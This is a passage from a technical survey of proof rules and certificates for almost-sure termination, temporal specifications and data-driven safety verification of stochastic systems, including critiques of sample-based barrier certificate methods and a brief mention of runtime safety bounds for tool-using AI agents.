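McIver, Morgan, Kaminski and Katoen took the main step in 2018, in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, by dropping the requirement that V fall on average. Their rule requires that V not rise on average and that, from any state where V = r, it fall by at least d(r) with probability at least p(r). The functions d and p are positive and never increase with r. For the symmetric walk with target zero, V(x) = x satisfies the rule with d = 1 and p = ½.

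Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana divide the work between two functions. The drift function V limits how far a run can stray, and the variant U, a whole number, measures the distance to the target. Both are nonnegative and equal zero exactly on the target. Elsewhere they must satisfy three conditions:

- E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x),
- for every r, U is at most some number H(r) on the states where V ≤ r,
- for every r, U falls with probability at least some ε(r) > 0 from each state where V ≤ r.

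The process then reaches the target with probability one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that V exceeds a given level r before arrival is at most V(x0)/r. While V stays at or below r, U is at most H(r), so H(r) consecutive decreases in U would bring the process to the target. Each stretch of H(r) steps has a chance of at least ε(r)^H(r) of ending in the target or above level r, so the process almost surely does not stay outside the target with V at or below r forever. The probability of never arriving is therefore at most V(x0)/r for every r, so it is zero.

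For the symmetric walk, V and U can both be x, with H(r) = r and ε = ½.

The completeness proof numbers the system's states 1, 2, 3, … and constructs V from them. A run that reaches the target visits only finitely many states on the way, so the probability of reaching a state numbered n or higher before the target tends to zero as n grows. There are therefore numbers n₁, n₂, … such that, from each of the first k states, the probability of reaching state n_k or higher before the target is at most 2^−k. V is the sum of these probabilities over all k. It is finite everywhere, does not rise on average, and is at least k from state n_k onwards. U is the length of the shortest path to the target.

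We can carry this out for the symmetric walk, which starts from x and reaches n before zero with probability x/n. Choosing n_k = k·2^k works and gives V(1) = 0.69 and V(10) = 2.68, with V growing roughly like the logarithm of x. This certificate is valid but much more complicated than V(x) = x.

The same techniques showed that the 2018 rule is complete, although its inventors had believed it was not. The techniques also gave an explicit proof for the random walk in the plane, which earlier rules could not handle. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (2026) turns a condition on costs into a question of reaching a target with probability one, and uses the rule to answer it.

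### Continuous states

Numbering the states works for programs with discrete random choices, but not for a robot whose position is a real number. In 2024 Majumdar, Sathiyanarayana and Soudjani proposed a rule for continuous states. Their completeness proof requires the weak Feller property, which roughly means that nearby states have similar distributions over next states. A continuous neural policy in continuous dynamics has this property, but a policy that chooses among a few discrete actions usually doesn't, because its action changes abruptly between some nearby states.

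*Formal Reasoning about Performance Models*, by Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues, removes the continuity condition and shows that the 2024 rule is unsound. The rule allows V to be zero on an "exempt set" around the target, where V may rise. The counterexample is a symmetric walk on 0, 1, 2, … that never reaches a separate target state. Position 0 is exempt, V(x) = x and U(x) = 2^−x. Each upward step lowers U, so U falls with probability at least ½ at every state. For each r, the fall has a fixed minimum size on the states where V ≤ r, as the rule requires. But the falls shrink as the walk climbs, and U never reaches zero.

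Labbadi and colleagues repair the rule by making the minimum fall depend on the value of U. At every state outside the target where U ≤ r, U must fall by at least d(r) with probability at least ε(r). The counterexample does not meet this condition, because U is at most 1 everywhere and no single d(1) is small enough for all its falls.

The repaired rule covers the drifting system x' = x + w, which also lacks a ranking supermartingale. Let V and U both be |x| outside the target |x| ≤ 0.2 and zero inside it. Outside the target, V does not rise on average, because the drop to zero on landing in the target outweighs the effect of overshooting it. Each step from outside the target also lowers U by at least 0.1 with probability at least 15 per cent. The system therefore reaches the target with probability one from every state.

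An example from the paper shows why ε has to depend on r. A walk at height x takes a Gaussian step with a probability that halves with each unit of height, and otherwise stays put. At height 10 it moves about once in a thousand steps, and the chance of falling by at least ½ in a given step is about 1 in 3,300. No constant ε works for all heights, but the walk still comes down to zero with probability one.

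The completeness proof uses layers instead of the numbering. Layer 0 is the target, and layer j adds the states with more than a 2^−j chance of entering layer j − 1 in one step. U is the number of a state's layer, and V again adds up escape probabilities, now those of leaving the layers before reaching the target. This sum may be infinite at some states, but the process enters them with probability zero from a given initial state, so the supporting invariant can exclude them. Completeness therefore holds for each initial state, and the certificate may depend on that state.

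Labbadi and colleagues had simulations of servers and networks in mind, and one of their case studies concerns two routers that exchange updates at regular intervals. In 1993 Floyd and Jacobson found by simulation that such routers synchronize, even with the random jitter that engineers had added to prevent this. Labbadi and colleagues use a drift and a variant to prove that two routers synchronize with probability one if the jitter is less than half the time needed to process a message. The proof assistant Lean has checked this proof and the soundness of the rule, which was a sensible precaution after what happened to the 2024 version.

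### Orey's theorem and the absorbing region

A Streett pair (A, B) requires a run to visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. Orey's theorem, a classical result on random processes, implies that this requirement holds with probability one if the probability of later visiting B is at least some fixed δ > 0 from every state in A.

The proof tracks the probability, at each step of a run, that the run will visit B later. With probability one, this probability tends to 1 if the run visits B infinitely often and to 0 if it does not. The probability is at least δ at every visit to A, so it cannot tend to 0 on a run that visits A infinitely often.

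The condition is not necessary. Suppose a process either alternates forever between a state in A and a state in B, or visits another state in A once and then stays forever in a fourth state outside both sets. Every run satisfies the Streett condition, but the process cannot reach B from the state in A that it visits only once. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, LICS 2026) handles such cases with an absorbing region J, a set outside A from which the probability of ever visiting A is at most 1 − γ, for a fixed γ > 0. A run may leave J and return to A, but by the same limit argument, with probability one a run that visits J infinitely often visits A only finitely often.

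Their decomposition turns any Streett condition into safety and termination problems. It needs a region I and, for each pair (A, B), an absorbing region J inside I, such that

- from every state in J, the probability of reaching A is at most 1 − γ,
- from every state in I, the process later enters B, enters J or leaves I with probability one,
- the process stays in I forever with probability at least p.

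The specification then holds with probability at least p. A barrier certificate can prove the bounds on reaching A and on leaving I, and the drift and variant can prove arrival in B, in J or outside I.

Suitable regions I and J always exist. If the specification holds with probability one, the region I can consist of the states from which it does. J can consist of the states of I outside A from which the probability of returning to A is at most ½. On a run that visits A only finitely often, this probability tends to zero, so the run eventually stays in J. If the specification holds with a lower probability, then for any chosen ε > 0, the region I can be a stochastic invariant from the earlier existence theorem whose bound is at most ε below the true probability.

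The simplified vehicles meet this condition easily. For "the gap equals 3 metres only finitely often", the first reward design of Abate and colleagues failed because the gap can return to 3 metres from any value. An absorbing region only requires the probability of return to be at most some constant less than one. All gaps of 4 metres or more qualify, since their return probability is at most ½.

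### The Lending Casino

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues illustrate their method with a casino that lends without limit. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. Once the gambler is in debt, the probability of winning falls to (1 − ε)/2. The casino wants to know whether the gambler eventually stays in debt forever, so A contains the solvent states, where the gambler's wealth w is at least 0, and B is empty.

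The gambler is certain to fall into debt, because a symmetric walk reaches every level, but the expected time until this happens is infinite. From a debt of n dollars, the probability of ever getting out of debt is ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^n. With ε = 0.02, this probability is 96 per cent at one dollar of debt and about 2 per cent at a hundred, and the gambler gets out of debt 24.5 times on average before staying in debt forever.

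| What to prove | Region | Function |
|---|---|---|
| The process never leaves I | I: all whole numbers | 0 |
| Debt is absorbing | J: w < 0 | ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^\|w\| in debt, 1 when solvent |
| The gambler reaches debt | Target: J | Drift and variant both w + 1 when solvent, 0 in debt |

Earlier real-valued certificates could not prove this property because the expected time is infinite. Kura and Unno had given a complete rule for such conditions in 2025, but its functions may take probability distributions as values, which makes them hard to search for automatically.

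Complete conditions for returning to a state infinitely often have existed since 1978 for countable systems in which every state is reachable from every other. They do not carry over to LTL because the product system usually violates this reachability assumption, for instance when the automaton has a "violated" state that it cannot leave.

### What holds on which state space

The decomposition theorem of Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues holds on any state space, countable or not, and so do their rules for the two safety conditions. They took their rules for reaching a target from McIver and colleagues and from Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, and those rules were complete only for countable systems. Abate and colleagues noted that a complete rule for reaching a target on continuous spaces would extend their result.

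That rule appeared in September 2026. In November, *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations*, by Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, combined it with the decomposition.

| Result | Property | State space | Complete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana | Reaching a target | Countable | Probability one, and lower bounds up to any ε |
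| Labbadi and colleagues | Reaching a target | General | Probability one, for each initial state |
| Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues: decomposition | All of LTL | General | Probability one, and lower bounds up to any ε |
| Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues: certificates | All of LTL | Countable | Probability one, and lower bounds up to any ε |
| Bahari Kordabad and colleagues | All of LTL | General | Probability one, for each initial state |

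### Continuous time without missed visits

A stochastic differential equation describes motion at every instant, while the rules above work step by step. Checking the state only at fixed times, such as every half second, would give the rules steps to work with, but it can change whether a specification holds. Brownian motion, for example, returns to zero at arbitrarily late times with probability one. The probability that it is exactly at zero at any fixed positive time is zero, so the samples miss every visit. *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (May 2026), a forerunner of the November paper, covered only bounded open targets, which exclude single points.

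Bahari Kordabad and colleagues attach one bit per target set to each sample. The bit equals 1 if the trajectory has visited that set since the previous sample, and 0 otherwise. The samples and bits together form the interval-hit process. For any sampling period, the trajectory visits a set at arbitrarily late times if and only if that set's bit equals 1 infinitely often.

The bits do not record the order of visits within an interval, and the truth of "a until b" can depend on that order. Listing the labels in the order they change would not work for Brownian motion, because once a path reaches the boundary of a region, it crosses that boundary infinitely often in any interval starting then, however short, so there is no next label to list.

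The solution is a hysteretic label, which switches on and off at different thresholds, like a thermostat. For example, a proposition becomes true when x reaches 1 and false only when x falls to −1. A continuous path needs some time to get from one threshold to the other, so the label changes only finitely often in any bounded period. An event-indexed process then records the state at each change, and "next" refers to the next change. This alters the specification slightly, because the label keeps its old value between the thresholds, and the designer has to decide how wide a band is acceptable.

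For either process, the specification holds with probability one from an initial state exactly when some certificate has V0 = 0 at that state. The paper works through four examples.

| System | Specification | Main idea of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| dX = −X dt + dW | Visit the point 0 at arbitrarily late times | Drift and variant 1 + x² after an interval without a visit, 0 after one with a visit |
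| dX = dt + dW | If visits to x ≤ 0 never cease, neither do visits to a set F | Absorbing region x ≥ 1 after an interval with no visit to x ≤ 0 |
| dX = −X dt + dW, thresholds ±1 | The label alternates between true and false forever | The next switch is certain to happen |
| A nonlinear system in the plane | Visit three squares in order at least once, and the last one again and again | Solutions of partial differential equations |

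The first example takes samples every half second, and the variant falls by at least ½ with probability at least 28 per cent. In the second, the state drifts to infinity. If F is bounded, the visits to F also stop, so a proof has to show that the visits to x ≤ 0 stop. From the absorbing region, the probability of another visit to x ≤ 0 is at most e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

The effect of fixed sampling is clearest for the alternating label. The specification holds with probability one for the list of label changes, but fails with probability one if we read the label at fixed intervals, because at some point the label keeps its value long enough for two consecutive readings to agree.

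The planar example has no certificate in closed form. The certificate's functions are probabilities that solve differential equations, and Bahari Kordabad and colleagues approximated them on a 256 by 256 grid. They found γ ≈ 0.004 for the absorbing region and a probability of at least about 0.038 for each required visit. They give no error bounds for these numbers, but the proof requires only that both be positive, which follows from a general theorem on such equations.

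All four certificates came from analyzing the particular system, not from an automatic search like the one used to find neural continuous-time certificates. None of the systems has a learned controller.

### Existence without a method of discovery

The completeness proofs build V from the probabilities of escape, J from the probabilities of return and I from the probability of satisfying the specification. Someone who already knew these probabilities would have little need for a certificate. The theorems also allow almost any function as a certificate, whereas a practical search covers only polynomials of some chosen degree or neural networks of some chosen size. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues note that a search over a fixed class of functions is still sound but may not find a certificate.

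Even simple systems may have no certificate in a simple class, such as the quadratic functions. *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems* (2025) determines when linear systems with additive noise have certificates and when those certificates cannot be quadratic. The drifting system has no quadratic certificate, since x² rises by 0.01 at every step, but |x| is a certificate for it.

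A queue is a harder case. Requests arrive at random at rate λ, and a server completes them at rate μ. The queue empties with probability one exactly when λ ≤ μ, and its length serves as both drift and variant. In a simulator, however, the state also includes the time of the next scheduled event. When that event is an arrival, the queue is certain to grow, so its length is no longer a supermartingale. For λ < μ, Labbadi and colleagues give a formula with a correction for the waiting time. For λ = μ, a certificate must exist but has no simple closed form. They avoid this problem by changing the model so that it draws random delays only when needed, which makes the queue length a certificate again.

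No algorithm can find certificates in every case. An ordinary program is a probabilistic program that never tosses a coin, so an algorithm that decided almost-sure termination would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Kaminski and Katoen proved in 2015 that deciding almost-sure termination on one input is harder still, as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input. No algorithm can even confirm all the true cases of a problem that hard.

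This also limits how easy a complete rule can be to check. If a computer could verify every correct certificate, it could list all candidates, test them in parallel and eventually confirm every true case. So for some systems, every certificate must involve conditions that no algorithm can verify. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's completeness result is therefore relative. They show how to express the certificates and their conditions in the language of arithmetic, and assume some way to establish which arithmetical statements are true.

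Completeness mainly changes what to do after a search for a certificate fails. With a complete rule, it makes sense to try a richer class of functions while also simulating the controller to look for violations, but inventing a new kind of certificate would not help. The failed search is still not evidence against the controller, because the function class may have been too small or the time limit too short.

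The proofs also suggest looking for J among the states from which the probability of returning to A is low, and simulation can estimate that probability. A verifier would then have to check the resulting certificate, because the estimates are not proofs. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues leave the automation of their rules to future work. Until then, a ranking supermartingale is usually a better choice for a controller that reaches its target in finite expected time, because it needs only one function and also bounds the waiting time.

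## Barrier certificates computed from samples of an unknown system, 2020 to 2026

Barrier certificates, ranking supermartingales and Streett supermartingales all constrain the post-expectation E[V(x') | x], the expected value of the certificate V at the next state. Computing it requires knowing the dynamics, the policy and the noise distribution. If one of these is unknown, samples have to replace it, and the number needed depends on which one is unknown.

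A verifier needs no samples if the neural controller's weights and the system's dynamics are known, even though people often call such controllers black boxes. It can evaluate the network and compute a bound on the post-expectation, as Žikelić and colleagues do.

If only the noise distribution is unknown, the same noise samples can be used to estimate the post-expectation at every state. In the running example, x' = 0.5x + w with V = x², the post-expectation is 0.25x² + x E[w] + E[w²], so only E[w] and E[w²] are unknown. With 10,000 recorded values of w, we can estimate E[w²], whose true value is 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.00014. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) covers finite-time safety in this setting.

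With a true black box, the only data are pairs of a state x and a next state x'. The expected value of the barrier function at the next state is then a separate unknown for each of infinitely many states x, so some assumption has to connect the sampled states to the rest.

The resulting guarantees contain two percentages, as in "safe with probability 80 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence". The probability refers to the noise in future runs. The confidence refers to the samples, so if we repeated the whole procedure many times, at most 1 per cent of the repetitions would produce a false claim.

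### Sampled states and a Lipschitz constant

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, search for a polynomial V that satisfies the finite-time barrier conditions. They scale V so that it is at most 1 on the initial states and at least λ on the unsafe set. If V grows by at most c per step on average, the probability of failure within T steps is at most (1 + cT)/λ. The method has four steps:

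1. Draw N states at random from the state space.
2. Run the system for one step from each of them M times, and average V over the M next states.
3. Solve a convex problem for λ, c and the coefficients of V, so that all conditions hold at the N states with as large a margin as possible.
4. Accept V if the margin is at least Lr, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the conditions and r is a radius that shrinks as N grows.

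Step 2 uses Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance of V(x') is at most σ² at every state, then the average of V(x') over M = σ²/(δ²β') draws at a given state is within δ of the true post-expectation with probability at least 1 − β'. The method adds δ to the condition to allow for this error.

Step 3 is an instance of the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi developed for control design. It solves a convex problem with d unknowns for N randomly drawn constraints. With confidence 1 − β, the solution then violates at most a fraction ε of all possible constraints, provided that

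N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

The number of state variables n appears only in step 4. The states that violate a condition fill at most a fraction ε of the state space. If r is large enough that a ball of radius r around any state, even one in a corner, fills more than that fraction, then every violating state is within distance r of a state where the conditions hold, so no violation can exceed Lr. The volume of a ball is proportional to rⁿ, so N grows like (1/r)ⁿ.

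The first case study by Salamati and colleagues has three connected rooms, an outdoor temperature of 10 °C and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 °C. The rooms start between 17 and 18 °C, the unsafe range is 29 to 30 °C, and the horizon is three steps of five minutes. With a quadratic V, the problem has 13 unknowns. They used 6 million states with 400 draws from each, or 2.4 billion transitions. The margin of 0.46 exceeded the required Lr of 1.5 × 0.26 = 0.39, so they certified safety with probability 80 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

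If the margin, the Lipschitz constant and the number of unknowns stayed the same, a slightly sharper version of the formula, which they use, would require the following numbers of states:

| Rooms | Sampled states |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 4 million |
| 4 | 270 million |
| 6 | 2 trillion |

The method needs a simulator because 2.4 billion five-minute steps would take about 23,000 years in a real building, and someone would have to reset the rooms to the same temperatures 400 times for each sampled state.

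The case study is also weaker than it looks. The model has no heaters, so the rooms cool down, and the true probability of reaching 29 °C within 15 minutes is practically zero. The stated goal is to keep the rooms between 17 and 29 °C, but in the printed model a room that starts at 17 °C cools to about 16.6 °C in the first step. This is outside the range from which the states were sampled, and the theory assumes that the system never leaves that range.

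The Lipschitz constant of 1.5 is another weak point, because it is estimated from samples and the 99 per cent confidence does not cover the risk that the estimate is too low. The printed V has a slope of about 4.7 near 30 °C, and the final check would fail with 4.7 as the constant. The conclusion may still hold, since V is steep only where all the conditions hold easily.

Two follow-up papers aim to reduce the number of samples. Salamati and Zamani (2022), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, use a "wait-and-judge" approach, solving the problem first and then counting how many sampled constraints determine the solution. If few do, the same samples support a smaller ε. Salamati and Zamani, in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, instead solve the problem repeatedly. The number of samples still grows with dimension as long as a Lipschitz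 constant has to cover the states between samples.

### Averaging over neighbouring states

Kernel methods need only one transition from each sampled state because they also average over its neighbours. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two states are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is largest when x = y and falls towards zero as they move apart. The estimate is a weighted sum over the N observed transitions from xi to xi':

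E[V(x') | x] ≈ w1(x)V(x1') + … + wN(x)V(xN').

The weights form a conditional mean embedding and are computed by a type of regularised regression. At x = 0.3, for example, a transition that started at 0.29 typically gets a large weight and one that started at −0.8 gets almost none. The weights do not depend on V, so a solver can use one set of samples to compare all candidates for V.

Each kernel k also defines a space of functions, made up of weighted sums of the functions k(x, ·) and the limits of those sums. The norm ‖V‖ measures the size and roughness of a function V in this space.

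Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2020), in *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings*, used such estimates in the backward recursion for the probability of staying safe and being in a target set at the final step. Their error bounds apply to one starting state at a time and are tighter where there are more data. They tested the method on a pendulum and a cart-pole system with neural controllers. The proof assumes that every function in the recursion belongs to the kernel's space. This assumption fails for continuous kernels, because their spaces contain only continuous functions and the first function in the recursion jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target.

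Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, apply the estimate to barrier certificates, where V can be smooth. Suppose the true embedding lies within a distance ε of the estimated one. The estimated post-expectation of any V in the space is then wrong by at most ε‖V‖κ, where κ is a constant for the Gaussian kernel. It is therefore enough to require, at every state,

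w1(x)V(x1') + … + wN(x)V(xN') ≤ V(x) + c − ε‖V‖κ.

Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025) implement this method in *LUCID*, a software tool they describe as the first to give quantified safety guarantees for black-box stochastic systems. The tool writes V as a sum of sines and cosines with limited frequencies. Such a function cannot change much between the points of a fine enough grid, so finitely many checks suffice and the search for V becomes a linear programme. In the first benchmark below, the smaller version of V uses a 520 by 520 grid. Its maximum can then exceed its largest value on the grid by at most about 1.2 per cent of the range of its grid values. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

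Schön and colleagues ran LUCID on two systems, using 1,000 observed transitions from each and a horizon of five steps. The first is a noisy, discrete-time version of the two-variable system from Prajna's thesis. In the second, a neural network with two layers of 200 units steers a car as it overtakes another vehicle.

| System | State variables | Coefficients of V | Radius ε | Certified probability of safety |
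|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prajna's system with noise | 2 | 71 | 0.001 | 36.3% |
| Prajna's system with noise | 2 | 199 | 0.001 | 50.0% |
| Overtaking car | 3 | 249 | 0 | 53.7% |
| Overtaking car | 3 | 249 | 0.021 | 5.07% |

Simulating Prajna's system from a single starting point gave a safety probability of 85 to 88 per cent. The certificate covers a set of starting points, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

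### What the kernel has to contain

The method uses far fewer samples than the scenario approach, but its assumptions are harder to check. The main one is that the true embedding belongs to the function space that the kernel defines. The space of the Gaussian kernel can approximate all smooth functions, but it doesn't contain them all, and it excludes even nonzero constant functions. Casablanca and colleagues incorrectly say that it includes all smooth functions.

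This matters for very simple controllers. If the policy in the running example were u = −x, the next state would be pure noise, x' = w. The post-expectation of any V would then be the same at every state, so the true embedding would lie outside the space. Adding a constant to the kernel fixes this case, but for an unknown system there is no way to know which correction is needed.

The radius ε is just as important because, far from all the samples, every weight tends to zero and so does the estimated post-expectation. Since V is nonnegative, the barrier condition then holds without any evidence, and only the term ε‖V‖κ guards against this. Schön and colleagues say that theoretical radii are usually far too conservative, so people often choose ε by hand or calibrate it on data. Schön and colleagues give no confidence level for the radii in their own benchmarks. They point out that with ε =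 0, the figure of 53.7 per cent applies only to the estimated system. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, by Tokmak, Krishnan and Schön, describes a similar problem in safe optimisation, where it is unclear how to obtain the norm of an unknown function reliably, and proposes estimating the norm from data.

The tool also approximates the estimated dynamics with a finite number of waves, and bounding the resulting error is still an open problem. The guarantees therefore depend on the kernel, the radius and this approximation.

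The error term also forces c to be positive if the system never leaves the modelled region and the true embedding lies strictly inside the radius. If c were zero, V would have to fall by at least a fixed amount on average at every step forever, which is impossible for a nonnegative function. Because c is positive, the bound on failure eventually reaches 1 however safe the system is.

In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) learn a kernel-based barrier together with the policy and use it to identify safety violations during training. More exploration improves the guarantees. Data collected during training do not fit the basic theory, which assumes that the sampled states are independent and uniformly distributed. Schön and colleagues suggest treating dependent data as a smaller number of independent samples.

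### Most states, for one step

Samples can support a weaker claim without a Lipschitz constant or a kernel assumption. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give guarantees that are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Such a guarantee may fail on a small fraction of states, and there is a small chance that the samples are unrepresentative.

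Their three guarantees all concern the probability that a system in the safe set is still there after the next step:

- Type I uses one transition from each sampled state. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α1 of the safe set, by volume, consists of states from which the system stays with probability at least 1 − α2.
- Type II makes the same kind of claim but uses several transitions from each state.
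- Type III also uses several transitions, but its bound on the probability of staying can vary from state to state.

With α1 and α2 at 5 per cent and δ at one in a million, type I needs 15,053 transitions for a system with two state variables and 114,253 for one with seven. The sample size depends on the number of coefficients in the barrier, which doubles with each additional variable in these experiments. Wu and colleagues nevertheless say that the sample size does not depend on the dimension.

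The barrier is unnecessary for type I. The method allows a function that is zero on the safe set and negative outside it. This function passes the test exactly when every sampled next state is in the safe set, and no function passes if one of them is outside. The test therefore only checks whether any sampled transition left the safe set. Observing 5,520 transitions without an exit gives the same guarantee in any dimension, because if the average exit probability were more than 0.25 per cent, the probability of seeing no exits would be below one in a million. Type II uses the same test.

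Type II reduces the number of states to sample. For two state variables, it needs 3,764 states with 45 transitions each. A state with more than a 5 per cent chance of exit would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one exit in 45 transitions, so if exits occur from only a few of the sampled states, few of them can have that high a chance of exit.

Wu and colleagues tested nine systems with two to seven state variables. Types I and II succeeded on five but failed on the other four, including a predator–prey model with strong noise, where some sampled transitions left the safe set. Type III still gave useful bounds for the predator–prey model, even near the edge of the safe set, where a sum-of-squares barrier computed from the full model gave bounds close to zero. However, the sum-of-squares bounds hold at every state, while the type III bounds may fail on about 5 per cent of the safe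 set.

The restriction to one step is necessary because a system may spend much of its time in the 5 per cent of states that the guarantee does not cover. In the running example, the states with |x| ≤ 0.05 make up 5 per cent of the safe interval, but the system spends about a third of its time there. A type I guarantee would remain true even if every step from these states left the interval.

Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the guarantee at each step while the system runs. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety for every trajectory. It also does not bound the risk of a typical trajectory, because the fraction of the volume that is safe gives little information about which states the controller visits. Even if every state had a 95 per cent chance of staying safe for one step, the guaranteed probability of remaining safe would fall below one half after 14 steps.

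### Using the same confidence twice

Wu and colleagues also criticise the statistics of earlier work. For example, they object to how a 2025 paper on policy synthesis by Nazeri, Badings and colleagues uses the same confidence parameter at several stages of its analysis. If 100 independent estimates are each correct with 99 per cent confidence, the probability that all of them are correct is about 37 per cent. A proof that depends on all 100 estimates must therefore divide the permitted probability of error among them.

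Another objection is that the published proof by Salamati and colleagues applies Chebyshev's inequality at a single state and then draws a conclusion about all N states. The inequality applies to one state and a V chosen in advance, but the proof requires accurate averages at every state for a V that the solver chooses after seeing the samples. In the three-room example, the proof allows an error probability of 0.005 at each state, so the averages at 30,000 of the 6 million states could be wrong by more than δ.

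Fixing this with Chebyshev's inequality alone would take 2.4 billion draws per state. But the noise in the example is Gaussian and very small, so large errors are much rarer than Chebyshev's inequality allows. Fewer than 100 draws per state would be enough for all 6 million states if V were fixed in advance. Covering every V the solver might choose would take more draws.

The paper by Salamati and colleagues contains a related mistake. In an extension, they try several values of an additional parameter κ, which makes V shrink at each step. Trying m values requires dividing the permitted error β by m, but the printed formula multiplies β by m, so trying more values would seem to require fewer samples.

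The kernel approach avoids this problem. If the true embedding lies within the radius ε, the error bound holds for every state and every V in the space at once, so the solver can choose V freely. The difficult part is justifying the radius.

### Beyond safety

Any method that produces finite-time barriers from data also works with the path-cutting method of Jagtap and colleagues, which splits a formula over finite runs into barrier problems. Schön and colleagues propose this for their kernel barriers. The combination still has the weaknesses of path cutting, including trivial bounds for formulas such as F a.

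*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) computes a reach-avoid bound from the logs of AI agents that use software tools. It groups situations into finitely many abstract states and counts how often each action leads from one to another. It then constructs a set of plausible probabilities around these frequencies and computes the bound for the worst case in that set. With three possible next states and 1,000 observations, for example, the probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by at most 0.13 in total, at 99.9 per cent confidence.

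The agent's earlier results influence which situations appear in the logs, so the number of observations for each state-action pair is random. The method therefore fixes a number for each pair in advance, uses exactly that many observations and discards the rest. If a pair has too few observations, the method allows any probabilities for it, which weakens the bound but keeps it valid.

Schön and colleagues also state conditions for learning a Streett supermartingale from data, which extends the approach to all of LTL. Their theorem, published in July 2026, partly fills the gap that Abate, Contro and colleagues had pointed out in May. It replaces the post-expectations with kernel estimates, but it needs a supporting invariant, which can be checked only if every possible next state is known. Schön and colleagues suggest assuming that the dynamics and the range of the noise are known, so that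 only the noise distribution has to be estimated from data.

The error term also limits this theorem, because it forces V to fall on average at every state of the invariant outside B. If the radius has any slack, the ranking argument shows that the system returns to B infinitely often. The theorem can therefore prove recurrence, but not persistence, where B is empty. Schön and colleagues report no experiments with the theorem.

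For reaching a target with probability one, *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* cites a paper by Majumdar, Rubab and Soudjani on learning certificates with kernels. The drift and variant conditions would need different estimates. The drift condition contains an ordinary post-expectation, while the variant condition concerns the probability that the variant U falls, which is the expected value of a function that jumps between 0 and 1. That function is not in the space of a continuous kernel, so a smooth lower bound would have to replace it.

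*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) studies Markov decision processes, in which the current state and chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. It shows that samples alone cannot certify almost-sure reachability in general, but that a certificate is possible given a positive lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities. If p_min = 0.01, for example, 1,000 samples from the same state and action miss a given possible transition with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the samples are likely to reveal every possible transition. The certificate is the expected time to reach the target, which is a ranking supermartingale.

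| Method | Property and horizon | Prior knowledge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamati and colleagues | Safety, finite time | Lipschitz constant and a bound on the variance of V | Probability bound for all initial states, with stated confidence |
| Thorpe and colleagues | Reach-avoid, finite time | Kernel space that contains the functions in the recursion | Estimate with an error bound, for one initial state at a time |
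| Schön and colleagues, Casablanca and colleagues | Safety, finite time | Kernel space that contains the embedding, and a valid radius | Probability bound for all initial states, with the confidence of the radius |
| Wu and colleagues | Safety, one step | None beyond independent samples | Probability bound for most states by volume, with stated confidence |
| *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* | Reach-avoid | Finite abstraction | Worst-case probability bound, with high confidence |
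| Schön and colleagues, Streett conditions | Recurrence, unbounded time | As for their barriers, plus all possible next states | Probability one, with the confidence of the radius |
| *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* | Reaching a target, unbounded time | Lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities | Probability one, learned from samples |

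## What samples cannot show about unbounded time

Two of the sample-based methods cover unbounded time: the Streett conditions of Schön and colleagues, and the certificates for almost-sure reachability that rely on a smallest transition probability p_min. Both require prior knowledge about which transitions are possible. Samples cannot provide that knowledge, because an event too rare to appear in them can still determine what happens in the long run.

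Suppose a robot returns to its charger every few minutes, forever. A second robot behaves the same way, except that at each step it has a fixed probability q > 0 of falling into a gap behind a shelf, where it stays forever. "Return to the charger infinitely often" holds with probability one for the first robot and probability zero for the second, because a robot with a fixed chance of falling at each step almost surely falls eventually.

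A test observes N transitions and then either certifies the property or does not. With probability (1 − q)^N, the second robot does not fall during the test, and the test behaves exactly as it would on the first robot. The test's chances of certifying the two robots therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 10⁻⁹ and N = 10⁶, this is about 0.1 percentage points, so a test that certifies the first robot 99 per cent of the time also certifies the second, which is certain to fall eventually, at least 98.9 per cent of the time.

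Collecting more samples does not help, because q can always be smaller. If a test wrongly certifies at most 1 per cent of the time on every system, it also certifies the good robot at most 1 per cent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and certifying one robot in a hundred at random. The argument covers tests that decide when to stop as the data come in. It also applies to tests that can start the robot anywhere, provided the gap exists for both robots and the good one never falls into it.

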